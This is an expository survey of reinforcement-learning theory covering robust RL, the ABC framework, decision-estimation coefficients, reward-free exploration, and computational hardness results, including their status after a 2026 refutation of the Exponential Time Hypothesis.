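*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) considers an agent that trains in one environment and then has to work in a slightly different one, such as a robot that trains on dry floors and later has to work on wet ones. The designer chooses a radius σ, and the agent looks for the policy with the best worst-case value over all transition probabilities within σ of those in the training environment. The robust Bellman equation replaces the expected value of the next state with the lowest expected value over these transition probabilities. The robust Bellman eluder dimension is the distributional eluder dimension of this equation's residuals, still measured on roll-ins in the training environment.

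The agent never observes the worst case, so it cannot use GOLF's targets directly. By a standard duality result, the lowest average equals the solution of an optimisation problem over two numbers, and this problem involves only an average over ordinary next states. The algorithm, RFL-φ, learns a function that gives the two numbers for every state and action. It uses the resulting worst-case targets in the squared loss and otherwise proceeds like GOLF.

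If the distance is the chi-squared divergence and the dual functions can represent the solution exactly, RFL-φ needs on the order of

H⁵ · (1 + √σ)² · D · log N / ε²

steps of experience, where D is now the robust dimension and N also counts the dual functions. Ghosh and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 per step. Converted to episodes and a total reward of at most 1, the bound is H²·(1 + √σ)²·D·log N/ε², which is GOLF's bound times (1 + √σ)². In a small environment with S states, D and log N are both about S·K, so the bound grows as S²K². An earlier robust algorithm needs S³K times a further polynomial factor.

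The result requires completeness for the modified equation. It also assumes that the altered environments never lead to a next state that is impossible in training. Without this restriction, the agent might have to prepare for states it cannot visit, and the number of episodes needed can be exponential.

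## A common framework for values and models, and exploration before the reward is known

Bilinear classes allow many kinds of test but require the results to be inner products. Bellman eluder dimension drops this requirement but allows only the Bellman error as a test. Zixiang Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) lift both restrictions in *A General Framework for Sample-Efficient Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, using a definition they call the admissible Bellman characterization (ABC).

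### A test without an inner product

The agent tests candidates with an estimation function, written

ℓ_g(oₕ; f, e, v)

Here oₕ is an observed transition at step h, and g is the candidate whose policy produced it. Candidate f supplies the prediction for the next step, e supplies the one for the current step, and v is a test function like those in the definition of witness rank. To test f, the agent sets e = f. For the Bellman error, ℓ is eₕ(sₕ, aₕ) − rₕ − V_f(sₕ₊₁), a formula that doesn't use g or v. The value of ℓ can also be a list of numbers, such as the gap between a robot's predicted and actual position in each direction.

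A coupling function Gₕ(f, g) takes the place of the inner product. It describes how candidate f performs on data from g's policy, and it must satisfy two inequalities for some κ between 0 and 1:

κ · |ℰ(f, π_f, h)| ≤ |Gₕ(f, f)|

Gₕ(f, g)² ≤ max over v of E[ ‖ E[ℓ_g(oₕ; f, f, v) | sₕ, aₕ] ‖² ]

The first inequality links the test to the Bellman error, so if f predicts more reward than its own policy earns, Gₕ(f, f) must be large at some step. The second guarantees that the learner can detect a large G from the data. A bilinear class is the special case in which G is the inner product of Wₕ(f) − Wₕ(f⋆) and Xₕ(g).

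Something still has to limit the number of surprises, and here it is the functional eluder dimension. It is the length of the longest sequence of candidates g₁, …, gₙ such that, for some ε′ ≥ ε and every t, there is a candidate f with

√( Σᵢ₍ᵢ<t₎ Gₕ(f, gᵢ)² ) ≤ ε′, but |Gₕ(f, gₜ)| > ε′

So f looks nearly correct on all the earlier policies but not on the new one. If G is the average Bellman error, this is the Bellman eluder dimension on roll-in distributions.

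### Separating error from noise

GOLF can use squared errors because it subtracts the variance of the targets. Zixiang Chen and colleagues extend this to other tests by requiring the estimation function to be decomposable:

ℓ_g(oₕ; f, e, v) − E[ ℓ_g(oₕ; f, e, v) | sₕ, aₕ ] = ℓ_g(oₕ; f, Tf, v)

The left side is the random part of the test result. The right side is the result the agent would get if it replaced e with Tf, another function from an auxiliary class that includes all the candidates. The agent can therefore estimate the random part by finding the function that fits best, and then subtract it.

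For the Bellman error, T applies one step of the Bellman equation, so decomposability amounts to completeness. For models, decomposability can follow from realizability. If ℓ is a model's prediction minus the actual outcome, its random part is the true model's prediction minus that outcome. Tf is then the true model for every f, and the true model is in the class by realizability.

The definition also requires a single test function v to be the best one at every state and action at once.

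The algorithm is OPERA, short for "optimization-based exploration with approximation". In each episode, the agent follows the candidate with the highest predicted start value among those that pass the following test at every step:

max over v of [ Σᵢ ‖ℓ(oₕⁱ; f, f, v)‖² − min over e of Σᵢ ‖ℓ(oₕⁱ; f, e, v)‖² ] ≤ β

The sums run over all earlier episodes, and the subscript of ℓ, omitted here, is the candidate followed in episode i. Otherwise OPERA works like GOLF, and the two are identical when the test is the Bellman error.

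If D_F is the functional eluder dimension at scale 1/√T, the regret is of order

(H/κ) · √(T · D_F · β)

where β is proportional to the logarithm of the covering number of the possible test results, plus smaller logarithmic terms.

### A robot with noisy movements

The gain is clearest for the kernelized nonlinear regulator, the robot model from the section on bilinear classes. Its next state is linear in known features, plus Gaussian noise. The bilinear-class framework tests such a model with a single number, the squared distance between the predicted and actual next states, minus the noise variance.

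Suppose a push moves a robot 0.80 metres on average, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and a candidate predicts 0.81. The mean squared distance between the prediction and the outcome exceeds the noise variance by only 0.0001. Single squared distances have a standard deviation of about 0.014, so the agent needs about 20,000 pushes to reduce the standard error of their average to 0.0001. OPERA compares the candidate's squared distances with those of the best fit on the same pushes. This cancels most of the noise, so about 400 pushes give the same precision. If the candidate's error were ten times smaller, the agent would need about 200 million pushes without the comparison and 40,000 with it.

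This difference carries over to the regret. The generalised bilinear class gives a bound of order T^(3/4), while Zixiang Chen and colleagues prove one of order

H² · d_φ · √(d_s · T)

up to logarithmic factors, where d_φ is the effective number of features and d_s is the dimension of the state. For a million episodes, T^(3/4) is about 32 times as large as √T. Theirs was the first general framework to achieve a √T rate for this model.

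The following table compares the number of episodes each framework requires, which is the listed value divided by ε². The values omit logarithmic factors and, for the eluder dimension and witness rank, the size of the class.

| Problem | Bilinear classes | Bellman eluder dimension | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear mixture of d simulators | d³H⁴ | Not covered | d²H² |
| Eluder dimension d_E, complete class | Not covered | d_E·H² | d_E·H² |
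| Witness rank W | Covered, no explicit rate | Not covered | W·H²·K/κ² |
| Kernelized nonlinear regulator | Covered, no explicit rate | Not covered | d_φ²·d_s·H⁴ |

ABC extends bilinear classes to problems with a low eluder dimension, and it extends Bellman eluder dimension with tests for models. Like bilinear classes, it leaves out two problems: grouping state-action pairs by their Q⋆ value, and linear Q⋆ with deterministic transitions.

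The rate for witness rank improves on that of Sun and colleagues by a factor of W·H, but it needs an extra assumption. For any two test functions in the class, the class must also contain every function that equals the first at some state-action pairs and the second at the rest. Zixiang Chen and colleagues call this assumption mild. However, two test functions that differ at m state-action pairs generate 2^m combinations, so the logarithm of the number of test functions, which appears in β, can grow in proportion to m. When the states are camera images, m can be very large.

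Decomposability also limits what the framework adds for value functions. The ABC definition includes every problem with a low Bellman rank, but for these problems OPERA's guarantee requires completeness. GOLF's guarantee also requires it, while those of OLIVE and BiLin-UCB do not.

### Weighing loss against information

All the algorithms so far explore by optimism. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) replaces optimism with an explicit trade-off between the reward lost in an episode and the information gained. Its theory also gives lower bounds, which Bellman rank and its successors do not provide.

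Each policy π here produces a random outcome, consisting of the total reward and everything that the agent observes in the episode. A model M gives the distribution M(π) of this outcome for every policy. Let f^M(π) be the average total reward of π in model M, and let π_M be the best policy there. The decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) of a model class, relative to a reference model M̄, is

dec_γ(M̄) = min over p of max over M of E[ f^M(π_M) − f^M(π) − γ · D²(M(π), M̄(π)) ]

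where the agent draws π from the distribution p. D² is the squared Hellinger distance ∫(√dP − √dQ)², which is zero when two distributions are identical and 2 when they never produce the same outcome.

We can read this as a game. The reference M̄ is the agent's current guess about the environment. The agent chooses how often to play each policy, and an opponent then chooses the true model. The agent's loss is the reward it gives up, minus γ times the amount of information it gets that distinguishes the true model from its guess. If the DEC is small, the agent can play so that it either gives up little reward or learns that its guess is wrong.

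Suppose there are ten buttons, and the agent estimates that each gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2. The opponent can raise the probability for one button to 1/2 + Δ. For small Δ, pressing that button gives about Δ² units of information, and pressing any other gives none. Averaged over the ten possible choices of button, the agent's regret minus γ times the information it gains is 0.9Δ − γΔ²/10, however it spreads its presses. With γ = 100, the opponent maximizes this value by choosing Δ = 0.045, which makes it about 0.02. If every press revealed the rewards of all ten buttons, the information term would be ten times as large, and the maximum would be about 0.002. In general, the DEC for A separate buttons is of order A/γ, and with full information it is of order 1/γ.

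The information term compares whole distributions because a reward's distribution can contain information that its mean does not. Foster, Kakade and colleagues describe a slot machine whose best arm pays only slightly more than the others, but its payout encodes the arm's number in distant decimal places. One pull of each arm is then enough to find the best, which a measure based on mean rewards would miss.

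### From estimation to decisions

The matching algorithm is Estimation-to-Decisions, or E2D. In each episode, an estimator produces a model M̂ₜ from the data so far. The agent substitutes M̂ₜ for M̄ in the definition of the DEC, finds the minimizing distribution p, and draws its policy from p. E2D doesn't need to search for the most optimistic candidate. It also doesn't just play the best policy for M̂ₜ, because that would explore too little.

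The regret bound takes only a few lines to prove. In every episode, the expected loss minus γ times the estimation error is at most the DEC, because the true model is one of the opponent's options. Summing over T episodes gives

regret ≤ T · max over t of dec_γ(M̂ₜ) + γ · (total estimation error)

For N models, a standard method keeps the expected total estimation error below ln N by averaging the models' predictions, with more weight on models that predicted past data well. With a DEC of A/γ, the bound is AT/γ + γ·ln N. Choosing γ to balance the two terms gives 2√(A·T·ln N).

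Conversely, every algorithm has a regret of at least about

max over γ of min( dec_γ · T, γ )

where the opponent may choose only models whose best reward exceeds the reference's by at most an amount of order γ/T. To see why, run the algorithm in the reference model and record how often it plays each policy. By the definition of the DEC, there is an alternative model in which these frequencies lose at least γ times the information they provide, plus the DEC. If they provide little information, the algorithm behaves almost the same way in the alternative as in the reference, and so it suffers the loss there. For A buttons, the lower bound is √(A·T), which is the best possible rate.

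The same method gives a lower bound of order 2^d when only Q⋆ is linear in d features, but only d when the transitions are also deterministic. *Bilinear Classes* and ABC cover neither case, so the DEC can separate a hard problem from an easy one where they give no guarantee. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, the DEC bounds the achievable regret from below and also determines how much the algorithm should explore.

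### Necessary and sufficient for what

Foster, Kakade and colleagues call the DEC necessary and sufficient for sample-efficient learning. Their theorem concerns whether regret can grow more slowly than T, in the sense of being at most of order T^p for some p below 1:

- If the DEC falls at least as fast as some power of 1/γ, an algorithm with such a regret exists. This direction assumes that the models can be estimated with a total error that itself grows more slowly than T. It also assumes that the class is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, along with milder technical conditions.
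- If the DEC falls more slowly than every power of 1/γ, no algorithm achieves such a regret. This direction does not require the models to be easy to estimate.

A refined version replaces the difficulty of estimating the model with the logarithm of the number of policies that could be optimal, or of the covering number of that set of policies.

This criterion is coarse. The tree with 2^30 leaves counts as learnable because its DEC, of order 2^30/γ, falls in inverse proportion to γ. Only the quantitative bound, √(2^30 · T), shows that the agent can make little progress in the first billion episodes.

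The upper bounds are also of limited use when the designer supplies value functions instead of models. Foster, Kakade and colleagues bound the DEC in terms of Bellman rank, witness rank, Bellman eluder dimension and bilinear classes. But to apply E2D to a class of value functions, we have to use a model class containing every environment consistent with them. For the kitchen robot, that includes every way the camera images might change, and estimating such a model can be far harder than finding a good policy. The DEC therefore explains why problems of low Bellman rank are learnable, but E2D's regret bound does not replace OLIVE's guarantee.

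### Closing the gaps

The original bounds left three gaps. The lower bound restricted the opponent to models close to the reference, it allowed only members of the class as references, and it did not contain the estimation error. Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, closed the first two by replacing the credit for information with a hard limit. In their constrained DEC, the opponent maximises the agent's loss over all models that satisfy

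E[ D²(M(π), M̄(π)) ] ≤ ε²

Up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable regret is then at least T times the constrained DEC at ε ≈ 1/√T and at most T times the constrained DEC at ε ≈ √(ln N/T). For A buttons, the opponent can set Δ to about ε√A without violating the limit, which again gives a lower bound of order √(A·T). The reference may now be a mixture of models, and the lower bound shows that such mixtures matter.

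Foster, Golowich and Han also give a version for sample complexity, in which the agent chooses one distribution over policies for exploring and another for its final answer. If one button gives no reward but displays the number of the best button, the agent can press it without penalty while exploring, because only the final policy is evaluated.

The factor of ln N remained. Fan Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024) explain in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* that it reflects how many possible answers the data must distinguish. The DEC misses this because its lower bound compares a reference with one alternative at a time, so it captures only how hard it is to collect informative data. In a linear bandit, a one-step problem whose rewards are linear in d features, learning takes on the order of d²/ε² episodes. The DEC gives only d/ε², and the other factor of d comes from the difficulty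 of estimation.

Their remedy adapts Fano's method, a classic tool for proving that an estimator needs enough data to tell many possibilities apart. They imagine a "ghost" run of the algorithm whose data are independent of the true model, and calculate the probability ρ that its answer is still good. If ρ is small, the real algorithm can succeed reliably only if its data differ from the ghost run's by an amount that grows with log(1/ρ). From this they derive another measure, the fractional covering number, which describes how hard it is to identify a near-optimal policy.

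Combining this measure with the DEC closes the remaining gap up to polynomial factors when the model class is convex. The measure also determines exactly which bandit problems an agent can learn in finite time, although the upper and lower bounds on the learning time can differ exponentially.

### Exploring without a reward

The DEC compares information gained with reward lost, which assumes that the agent already receives the reward it is meant to maximize. But designers often struggle to write down a reward function that captures the task, or want one round of exploration to serve many tasks. In reward-free exploration, the agent first runs episodes without any reward. The designer then reveals a reward function R from a known set, and the agent must find a policy whose value under R is within ε of the best, without collecting more data.

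Running OLIVE separately for every possible reward function multiplies the number of episodes by the number of reward functions. In *On the Statistical Efficiency of Reward-Free Exploration in Non-Linear RL*, Jinglin Chen, Modi and colleagues run it once, with a reward of zero at every step. Every policy then earns nothing, so any candidate value function that predicts a positive total is wrong, and an optimistic agent explores to find where the prediction fails.

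Their algorithm, RFOLIVE, starts with a class F whose members predict only the reward after the current step. Adding R to a member gives an ordinary candidate Q-function for R. The online phase takes place before the designer reveals R:

1. The agent forms a new class from all the differences f − f′ between members of F.
2. It runs OLIVE on this class with zero reward, until the most optimistic survivor predicts almost nothing.
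3. It saves every batch that it used to eliminate candidates, together with the step it tested and the policy it followed.

The offline phase uses only the saved batches:

4. The agent adds R to every member of F.
5. It estimates the average Bellman error of each resulting candidate on every saved batch, now including the reward, and discards the candidate if any of these errors exceeds half the threshold used online.
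6. Among the survivors, it picks the one that predicts the most reward and returns its greedy policy.

For example, suppose the commuter explores the city before she knows the costs of lateness and a taxi. One function in F assumes that a bus is always in sight and predicts 0.9 for walking to the bus stop. Another predicts 0.75, the correct value under the costs used earlier. The difference between the two functions predicts 0.15. If this difference function predicts zero at the next step, its error is 0.15 when there is no reward. She therefore walks to the bus stop, eliminates the difference function, and keeps her record of how often a bus was in sight. Once she knows the costs, she uses the same record to calculate an error of 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15 for the candidate that predicted 0.9, and discards it too.

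The proof generalises this example. Suppose a candidate g for the revealed reward has a large positive Bellman error at step h under its own policy. We can construct a function that equals g's Bellman error at step h, is zero afterwards, and at earlier steps gives the largest average error at step h the agent could reach from there. With zero reward, this function has the same error as g at step h and no error at any other step. It also predicts a large total reward from the start, so OLIVE must have eliminated it online, and the same batch of data can be used to detect g's error.

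### What the guarantee assumes

The construction works only if all these functions belong to the class of differences, which is why RFOLIVE requires completeness. Applying the zero-reward Bellman operator to any member of F, with or without a reward function added, must give a member of F. Applying it to the difference between two members must give another such difference. RFOLIVE also requires realizability for every reward function in the set.

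Jinglin Chen and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 per step. Let D be the Q-type Bellman eluder dimension of the class of differences under zero reward, and let d_F and d_R be roughly the numbers of adjustable weights in F and in the reward functions. The number of episodes is then of order

(H⁷ · d_F + H⁵ · d_R) · D² / ε²

up to logarithmic factors. If the total reward is at most 1, this becomes H⁵·d_F + H³·d_R in place of the bracket. The first term is H² times the corresponding term for OLIVE, because the agent needs a stricter threshold to explore thoroughly enough for every reward function. A reward-free version of GOLF might save a factor of H·D, but Jinglin Chen and colleagues leave this to future work.

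The V-type version needs K times as many episodes, because the agent again takes a random action at the tested step. Offline, this version must also test each candidate with the actions that every online candidate would have taken at that step, since one of those actions may have exposed the error.

Earlier methods for reward-free exploration with linear completeness or low-rank transitions assumed that the agent could reach every direction in feature space with some minimum probability. RFOLIVE does not need this assumption. Suppose a door opens once in a million episodes. An agent would need about a million episodes to reach the room behind it once, but a mistake about the room changes a candidate's average prediction by at most a millionth of the largest possible reward. RFOLIVE can leave the room unexplored because it only has to find mistakes that matter on average.

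For low-rank transitions of dimension d with unknown features, RFOLIVE's bound is of order H⁸d³K/ε², times the logarithm of the number of possible feature lists, plus a smaller term for the reward functions. The earlier bound by Modi and colleagues grows with d¹¹ and K¹⁴, and depends on the minimum probability of reaching each hidden factor. With four actions, K¹⁴ is about 268 million. In linear MDPs, RFOLIVE's bound of order d³H⁸/ε² episodes is still far above the known lower bound of d²H²/ε².

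### Which assumptions are indispensable

When the agent knows the reward, OLIVE needs only realizability. Jinglin Chen and colleagues give an example in which RFOLIVE fails without completeness, but this does not rule out other algorithms. They conjecture that realizability alone is not enough for any algorithm to explore efficiently without a reward.

Linear completeness is provably not enough if the designer does not know the features. Suppose the designer has a list of possible feature maps, one of which satisfies linear completeness. In some environments, every algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows either polynomially with the list's length or exponentially with H. With low-rank transitions, by contrast, the number grows only logarithmically with the list's length.

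The difference comes from the incorrect entries on the list. With low-rank transitions, one step of the Bellman equation turns any function into a linear function of the true features, so a class built from the whole list is still complete. Linear completeness guarantees this only for functions that are linear in the true features, so a class that includes candidates built from the wrong features may not be complete.

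The lower bound still holds if the agent knows the reward from the start, has a simulator that it can start in any state, and can reach every direction in feature space, so the difficulty does not come from the missing reward.

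## Why the algorithm is hard to run

The bounds in the previous sections count only episodes, not the computation between them. The number of candidates N enters OLIVE's bound only through its logarithm, but the agent still has to calculate all N test results. In an environment with 100 states and four actions, there are 4^100 policies, or about 10^60. The natural logarithm of that number is only 139, but no computer could check every policy.

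### One search per round

The agent doesn't need the full list of survivors, only the most optimistic one. Dann, Agarwal and colleagues (2018), in *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations*, write the search for it as an optimisation problem. A candidate here is a policy π together with a function g that assigns one value to each context. After t failed rounds, the agent has saved batches D₁, …, Dₜ and must solve

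maximise the average of g(x₁) over the first contexts

subject to | average over Dᵢ of K · 1[a = π(x)] · ( g(x) − r − g(x′) ) | ≤ φ, for i = 1, …, t

Every failed round adds one constraint. The Bellman rank limits the number of constraints, but it doesn't make the search among the candidate value functions easier.

Fast solvers for constrained problems usually need the set of permitted solutions to be convex, which means that the average of any two permitted solutions is also permitted. The maximum over actions in the Bellman equation breaks this convexity. Suppose the commuter's data require a candidate's value for walking to the bus stop to equal the larger of its values for waiting there and taking a taxi. Candidates with values of 1, 1 and 0 for walking, waiting and the taxi, or 1, 0 and 1, both meet this requirement, but their average, with values of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, does not. *Linear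 Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions* points out that OLIVE, GOLF and BiLin-UCB all have to solve non-convex problems, even when every candidate is a weighted sum of known features.

### Building OLIVE from standard routines

A non-convex problem can still be manageable in practice, as the training of neural networks shows. Dann and colleagues therefore ask whether an agent could run OLIVE using optimisation routines that already work well. They treat each routine as an oracle, meaning that the analysis takes its answers for granted and counts each call as one operation. They allow three:

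- Cost-sensitive classification receives a list of contexts with a cost for each action, and returns the policy in the class with the lowest average cost.
- Linear programming returns the value function that maximises a weighted sum of its values at given contexts, subject to limits on other such sums.
- Least-squares regression returns the value function with the smallest squared error on given targets.

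An algorithm is oracle-efficient if it needs only polynomially many basic operations and oracle calls. Cost-sensitive classification is intractable in the worst case, but it reduces to binary classification, for which good practical methods exist.

OLIVE is not oracle-efficient if P ≠ NP, that is, if some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. This holds even if φ = 0 and the agent knows every average exactly. The proof uses small environments where all three oracles are fast and the classes contain every possible table of values and every possible policy. The classification oracle, for example, only has to add up each action's losses in each state and pick the action with the smallest total. But finding OLIVE's next policy in these environments is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. If a polynomial number of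 oracle calls were enough, the whole search would take polynomial time, which P ≠ NP rules out. For the same reason, adding another oracle that is fast for tables would not help.

Dann and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to choosing the policy and the values jointly. OLIVE constrains only the average error over the states a policy reaches, so an error in one state can offset an error in another. The agent therefore can't choose an action for one state without considering the others. If the constraints applied to each state separately, it could work backwards through the table.

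The theorem shows that OLIVE is hard to run even in environments that an agent can learn quickly by other methods. It doesn't rule out another oracle-efficient algorithm that works in every environment with few hidden states.

### What VALOR achieves

Dann and colleagues have such an algorithm, VALOR (Values stored Locally for RL), for a narrower setting. The first hidden state and all transitions between hidden states must be deterministic, and each observation must be enough to identify the hidden state. The policy and value-function classes must contain the optimal policy and the optimal value function. Observations and rewards can be random, so the kitchen robot qualifies if its movements are exact and only the images vary.

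Like its 2016 predecessor, VALOR explores hidden states depth-first. It stores an estimate of the optimal value of every hidden state it has explored. When it reaches a hidden state by a new path, it solves two linear programs to find the highest and lowest average value that any function consistent with the stored estimates could assign to the images there. If the two values are close, VALOR uses their midpoint and goes no further along that path. Otherwise it explores the state's successors and then calculates the state's value from theirs.

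The stored numbers make it possible to choose the value function and the policy separately, whereas OLIVE chooses them together. Once the values of the next states are fixed, finding the best policy for the current step is a classification problem. The forerunner instead tested each candidate's squared Bellman error, which involves both the value function and its policy and has no obvious efficient solution.

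The functions may also happen to agree about a state that VALOR has never visited. To catch this, VALOR runs the policy it has calculated and compares the reward with the prediction. If the reward is too low, it explores along the routes the policy took.

With M hidden states per step, VALOR makes on the order of MH²/ε classification calls and MKH²/ε linear-programming calls, up to logarithmic factors. For the robot in a grid of 100 cells with four actions, H = 30 and ε = 0.1, this is about 900,000 and 3.6 million calls. The number of episodes is of order

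M³H⁸K · log N / ε⁵

where N counts pairs of a value function and a policy. In the same example, this is about two trillion times OLIVE's bound, ignoring constants and logarithms. Dann and colleagues were looking for a tractable method and did not try to minimise the number of episodes. A variant with different oracles has a better bound than the 2016 algorithm.

VALOR's approach probably does not extend to random transitions, because the agent may be unable to return to a hidden state often enough to store its value. Dann and colleagues also construct environments with random transitions where constraining average values, as VALOR does, makes an algorithm miss a valuable state.

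### A logic puzzle inside a linear problem

In one family of problems with low Bellman rank, Q⋆ and V⋆ are both linear in d known features. BiLin-UCB needs only polynomially many episodes for these problems. However, *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under the standard assumption that NP ≠ RP, no randomised algorithm can find a policy within 1/4 of the optimum, with error probability 1/10, in time polynomial in d. This holds for two actions, deterministic transitions, random rewards and a horizon proportional to d, even if the algorithm can query the reward, next state and features of any state and action.

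NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which a yes answer has a short proof that is quick to check. RP contains those that a fast randomised algorithm can decide, where the algorithm never wrongly answers yes and has a limited probability of wrongly answering no. Every problem in P is also in RP, so NP ≠ RP is a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which Dann and colleagues assume.

The proof encodes a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, as an environment. The puzzle has v variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c". A solution makes every clause true. In the environment, each state is an assignment of values to the variables. The agent sees a clause that the assignment violates, and its three actions each flip one of the variables in that clause. (Kane and colleagues split each choice into two steps so that the agent needs only two actions.) At least one of the three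 flips brings the agent closer to the solution, because the solution satisfies the clause. Reaching the solution earns a large reward. An agent that runs out of time has only a tiny probability of receiving a reward.

The optimal values are linear because they are low-degree polynomials in the number of variables where an assignment w differs from the solution w⋆. If we write true as 1 and false as −1, this number is (v − w · w⋆)/2. Expanding the polynomial gives a weighted sum whose features depend only on the current state and whose weights are products of the entries of w⋆. The agent knows the features but would have to solve the puzzle to find the weights.

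Suppose a fast learning algorithm existed. Someone who wanted to solve the puzzle could run it in a simulated copy of the environment without knowing w⋆. They could check whether an assignment satisfies every clause, and return a reward of zero whenever the learner runs out of time. For a polynomial-time learner, the simulation would almost never differ from the real environment. If the learner found a good policy, that policy would lead to the solution.

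The hardness result depends on the rewards being random. If they were deterministic, the learner could observe the tiny expected reward at the end after one attempt and infer from it how far away the solution was. In that case, an algorithm by Wen and Van Roy needs only on the order of d·H time.

### What fell in October 2026

The same paper has a second, stronger lower bound. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) raised it to an exponential one by dividing the search into rounds in which the agent has to flip many variables. This makes the expected reward at the end exponentially small, so a learner would need exponentially many attempts to get any information from it. Both bounds assume the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that for some constant c > 0, no randomised algorithm can decide 3-SAT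 with v variables in time 2^(cv).

That hypothesis is false. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, found by one of its models. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, gives the new algorithm's running time for v variables as

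2^O(v · log log v / √(log v))

times a polynomial in the size of the formula. The exponent eventually falls below cv for every c > 0. The original hypothesis concerned deterministic algorithms, but Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, notes that the new algorithm is deterministic. A deterministic algorithm is a randomised one that makes no use of chance, so the randomised hypothesis falls too.

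The running time is still far from polynomial, so the refutation leaves NP ≠ RP and P ≠ NP untouched. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) lists P versus NP among the problems still unsolved in November. The hardness results therefore divide as follows:

| Result | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OLIVE is not oracle-efficient (Dann and colleagues) | P ≠ NP | Stands |
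| Linear Q⋆ and V⋆, two actions: no polynomial-time algorithm (Kane and colleagues, 2022) | NP ≠ RP | Stands |
| The same problem: no algorithm with time d^O(log d / log log d) (Kane and colleagues, 2022) | Randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis | Lost its support |
| Three actions: time exponential in about the fourth root of d or H, whichever is smaller (Kane and colleagues, 2023) | Randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis | Lost its support |
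| Three actions, d at least H^(log H): time exponential in about √H (Kane and colleagues, 2023) | Randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis | Lost its support |

*Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) also uses the randomised hypothesis, so any results it derives from that hypothesis have lost their support.

A lower bound may still be true even if the hypothesis behind it fails, and the constructions that turn a fast learner into a fast puzzle solver remain correct. By the 2022 construction, a learner with the running time in the third row would decide puzzles with at most one solution in time 2^O(v/log v), which is faster than OpenAI's algorithm for large v. The 2023 bounds ignore logarithmic factors in the exponent, so they should follow from the weaker hypothesis that 3-SAT takes time 2^(v/(log v)^C) for some constant C.

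The refutation also doesn't make any learning algorithm faster in practice. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### Linear problems with fast algorithms

In a linear MDP, where the transitions and rewards are linear in known features, an agent can explore without searching for a globally optimistic candidate. The LSVI-UCB algorithm estimates values by regression, working backwards from the last step, and adds a bonus to the value of each state and action. The bonus is large in directions of feature space that the agent has rarely visited and shrinks as data accumulate. The bonus makes the agent optimistic locally, and each step takes little more computation than a least-squares fit.

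The standard fast algorithm works in a linear MDP because a Bellman step there produces a linear function even when its input includes bonuses. Linear Bellman completeness guarantees a linear result only when the input is linear in the features, and the usual bonuses are not. The assumption is therefore enough to learn from few episodes but too weak for this algorithm.

*Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions* overcomes this with specially designed bonuses that stay linear after a Bellman step. It gives the first polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed number of actions, but both the running time and the number of episodes are of order

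(H · d · K / ε)^O(K)

If the exponent were exactly K, then with H = d = 10 and ε = 0.1, two actions would give four million and ten actions would give 10^40. The method also assumes a bound on the size of the weights. It remains open whether a polynomial dependence on K is possible when transitions are random.

When transitions are deterministic, the number of actions is no longer an obstacle. *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (2024) made progress on this case, but its algorithm needs an oracle that finds, among all state-action pairs, the one whose features score highest under given weights. The algorithm in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) needs only the best action in a given state, which an agent with finitely many actions can find by trying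 each one. The first state and the rewards may still be random.

Their algorithm explores one step of the episode at a time:

1. It keeps track of the directions in feature space that its policies have reached at the current step.
2. It picks a direction outside these, pretends that the reward is the component of the features along it, and uses regression to find a policy that maximises this reward. It does the same with the sign reversed.
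3. If one of the two policies reaches new features often enough, the algorithm saves that policy and adds a new direction. There are only d dimensions, so this happens at most d times per step.
4. When no remaining direction yields anything new, it moves on to the next step.

The transitions are deterministic and the artificial rewards have no noise, so the regression is exact in every direction the data cover. This prevents errors from building up from one step to the next, which would happen with random transitions. After exploring, the algorithm estimates the weights of the real, noisy rewards and plans as if those estimates were exact. Both the number of episodes and the computation are polynomial in H, d and 1/ε.

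Kane and colleagues' hard environments also have deterministic transitions, random rewards and few actions, but only the optimal values are linear, and the function class need not be complete. So completeness can determine whether the computation is tractable, even though OLIVE's bound on the number of episodes doesn't require it.

### A penalty instead of constraints

None of these algorithms handles neural networks. For those, *Maximize to Explore* (2023) keeps OLIVE's optimism but eliminates nothing. Before each episode, the agent picks the candidate that maximises

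V_f(x₁) − η · Σₕ Lₕ(f)

Here V_f(x₁) is the reward that f predicts from the start, Lₕ(f) measures how badly f fits the data collected so far at step h, and η is a weight the designer chooses. When f is a value function, Lₕ is its squared Bellman error minus that of the best fit, as in GOLF. When f is a model, Lₕ is the negative log-likelihood of the data.

In the earlier task with states A and B, take η = 1. The agent first follows f₂, which predicts 0.9, and receives 0.3 in A. The squared error of 0.36 lowers the score of f₂ to 0.54, and the score of f₄ also falls, from 0.7 to 0.54. The agent then follows f₃, which predicts 0.8 but is wrong by 0.2 about B. Each visit to B lowers the score of f₃ by only 0.04, so it takes five visits to fall to 0.6, the score of the correct f₁. With η = 10, one visit would be enough. But if η is too large, random noise in the losses can outweigh the predictions,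 and the agent stops exploring.

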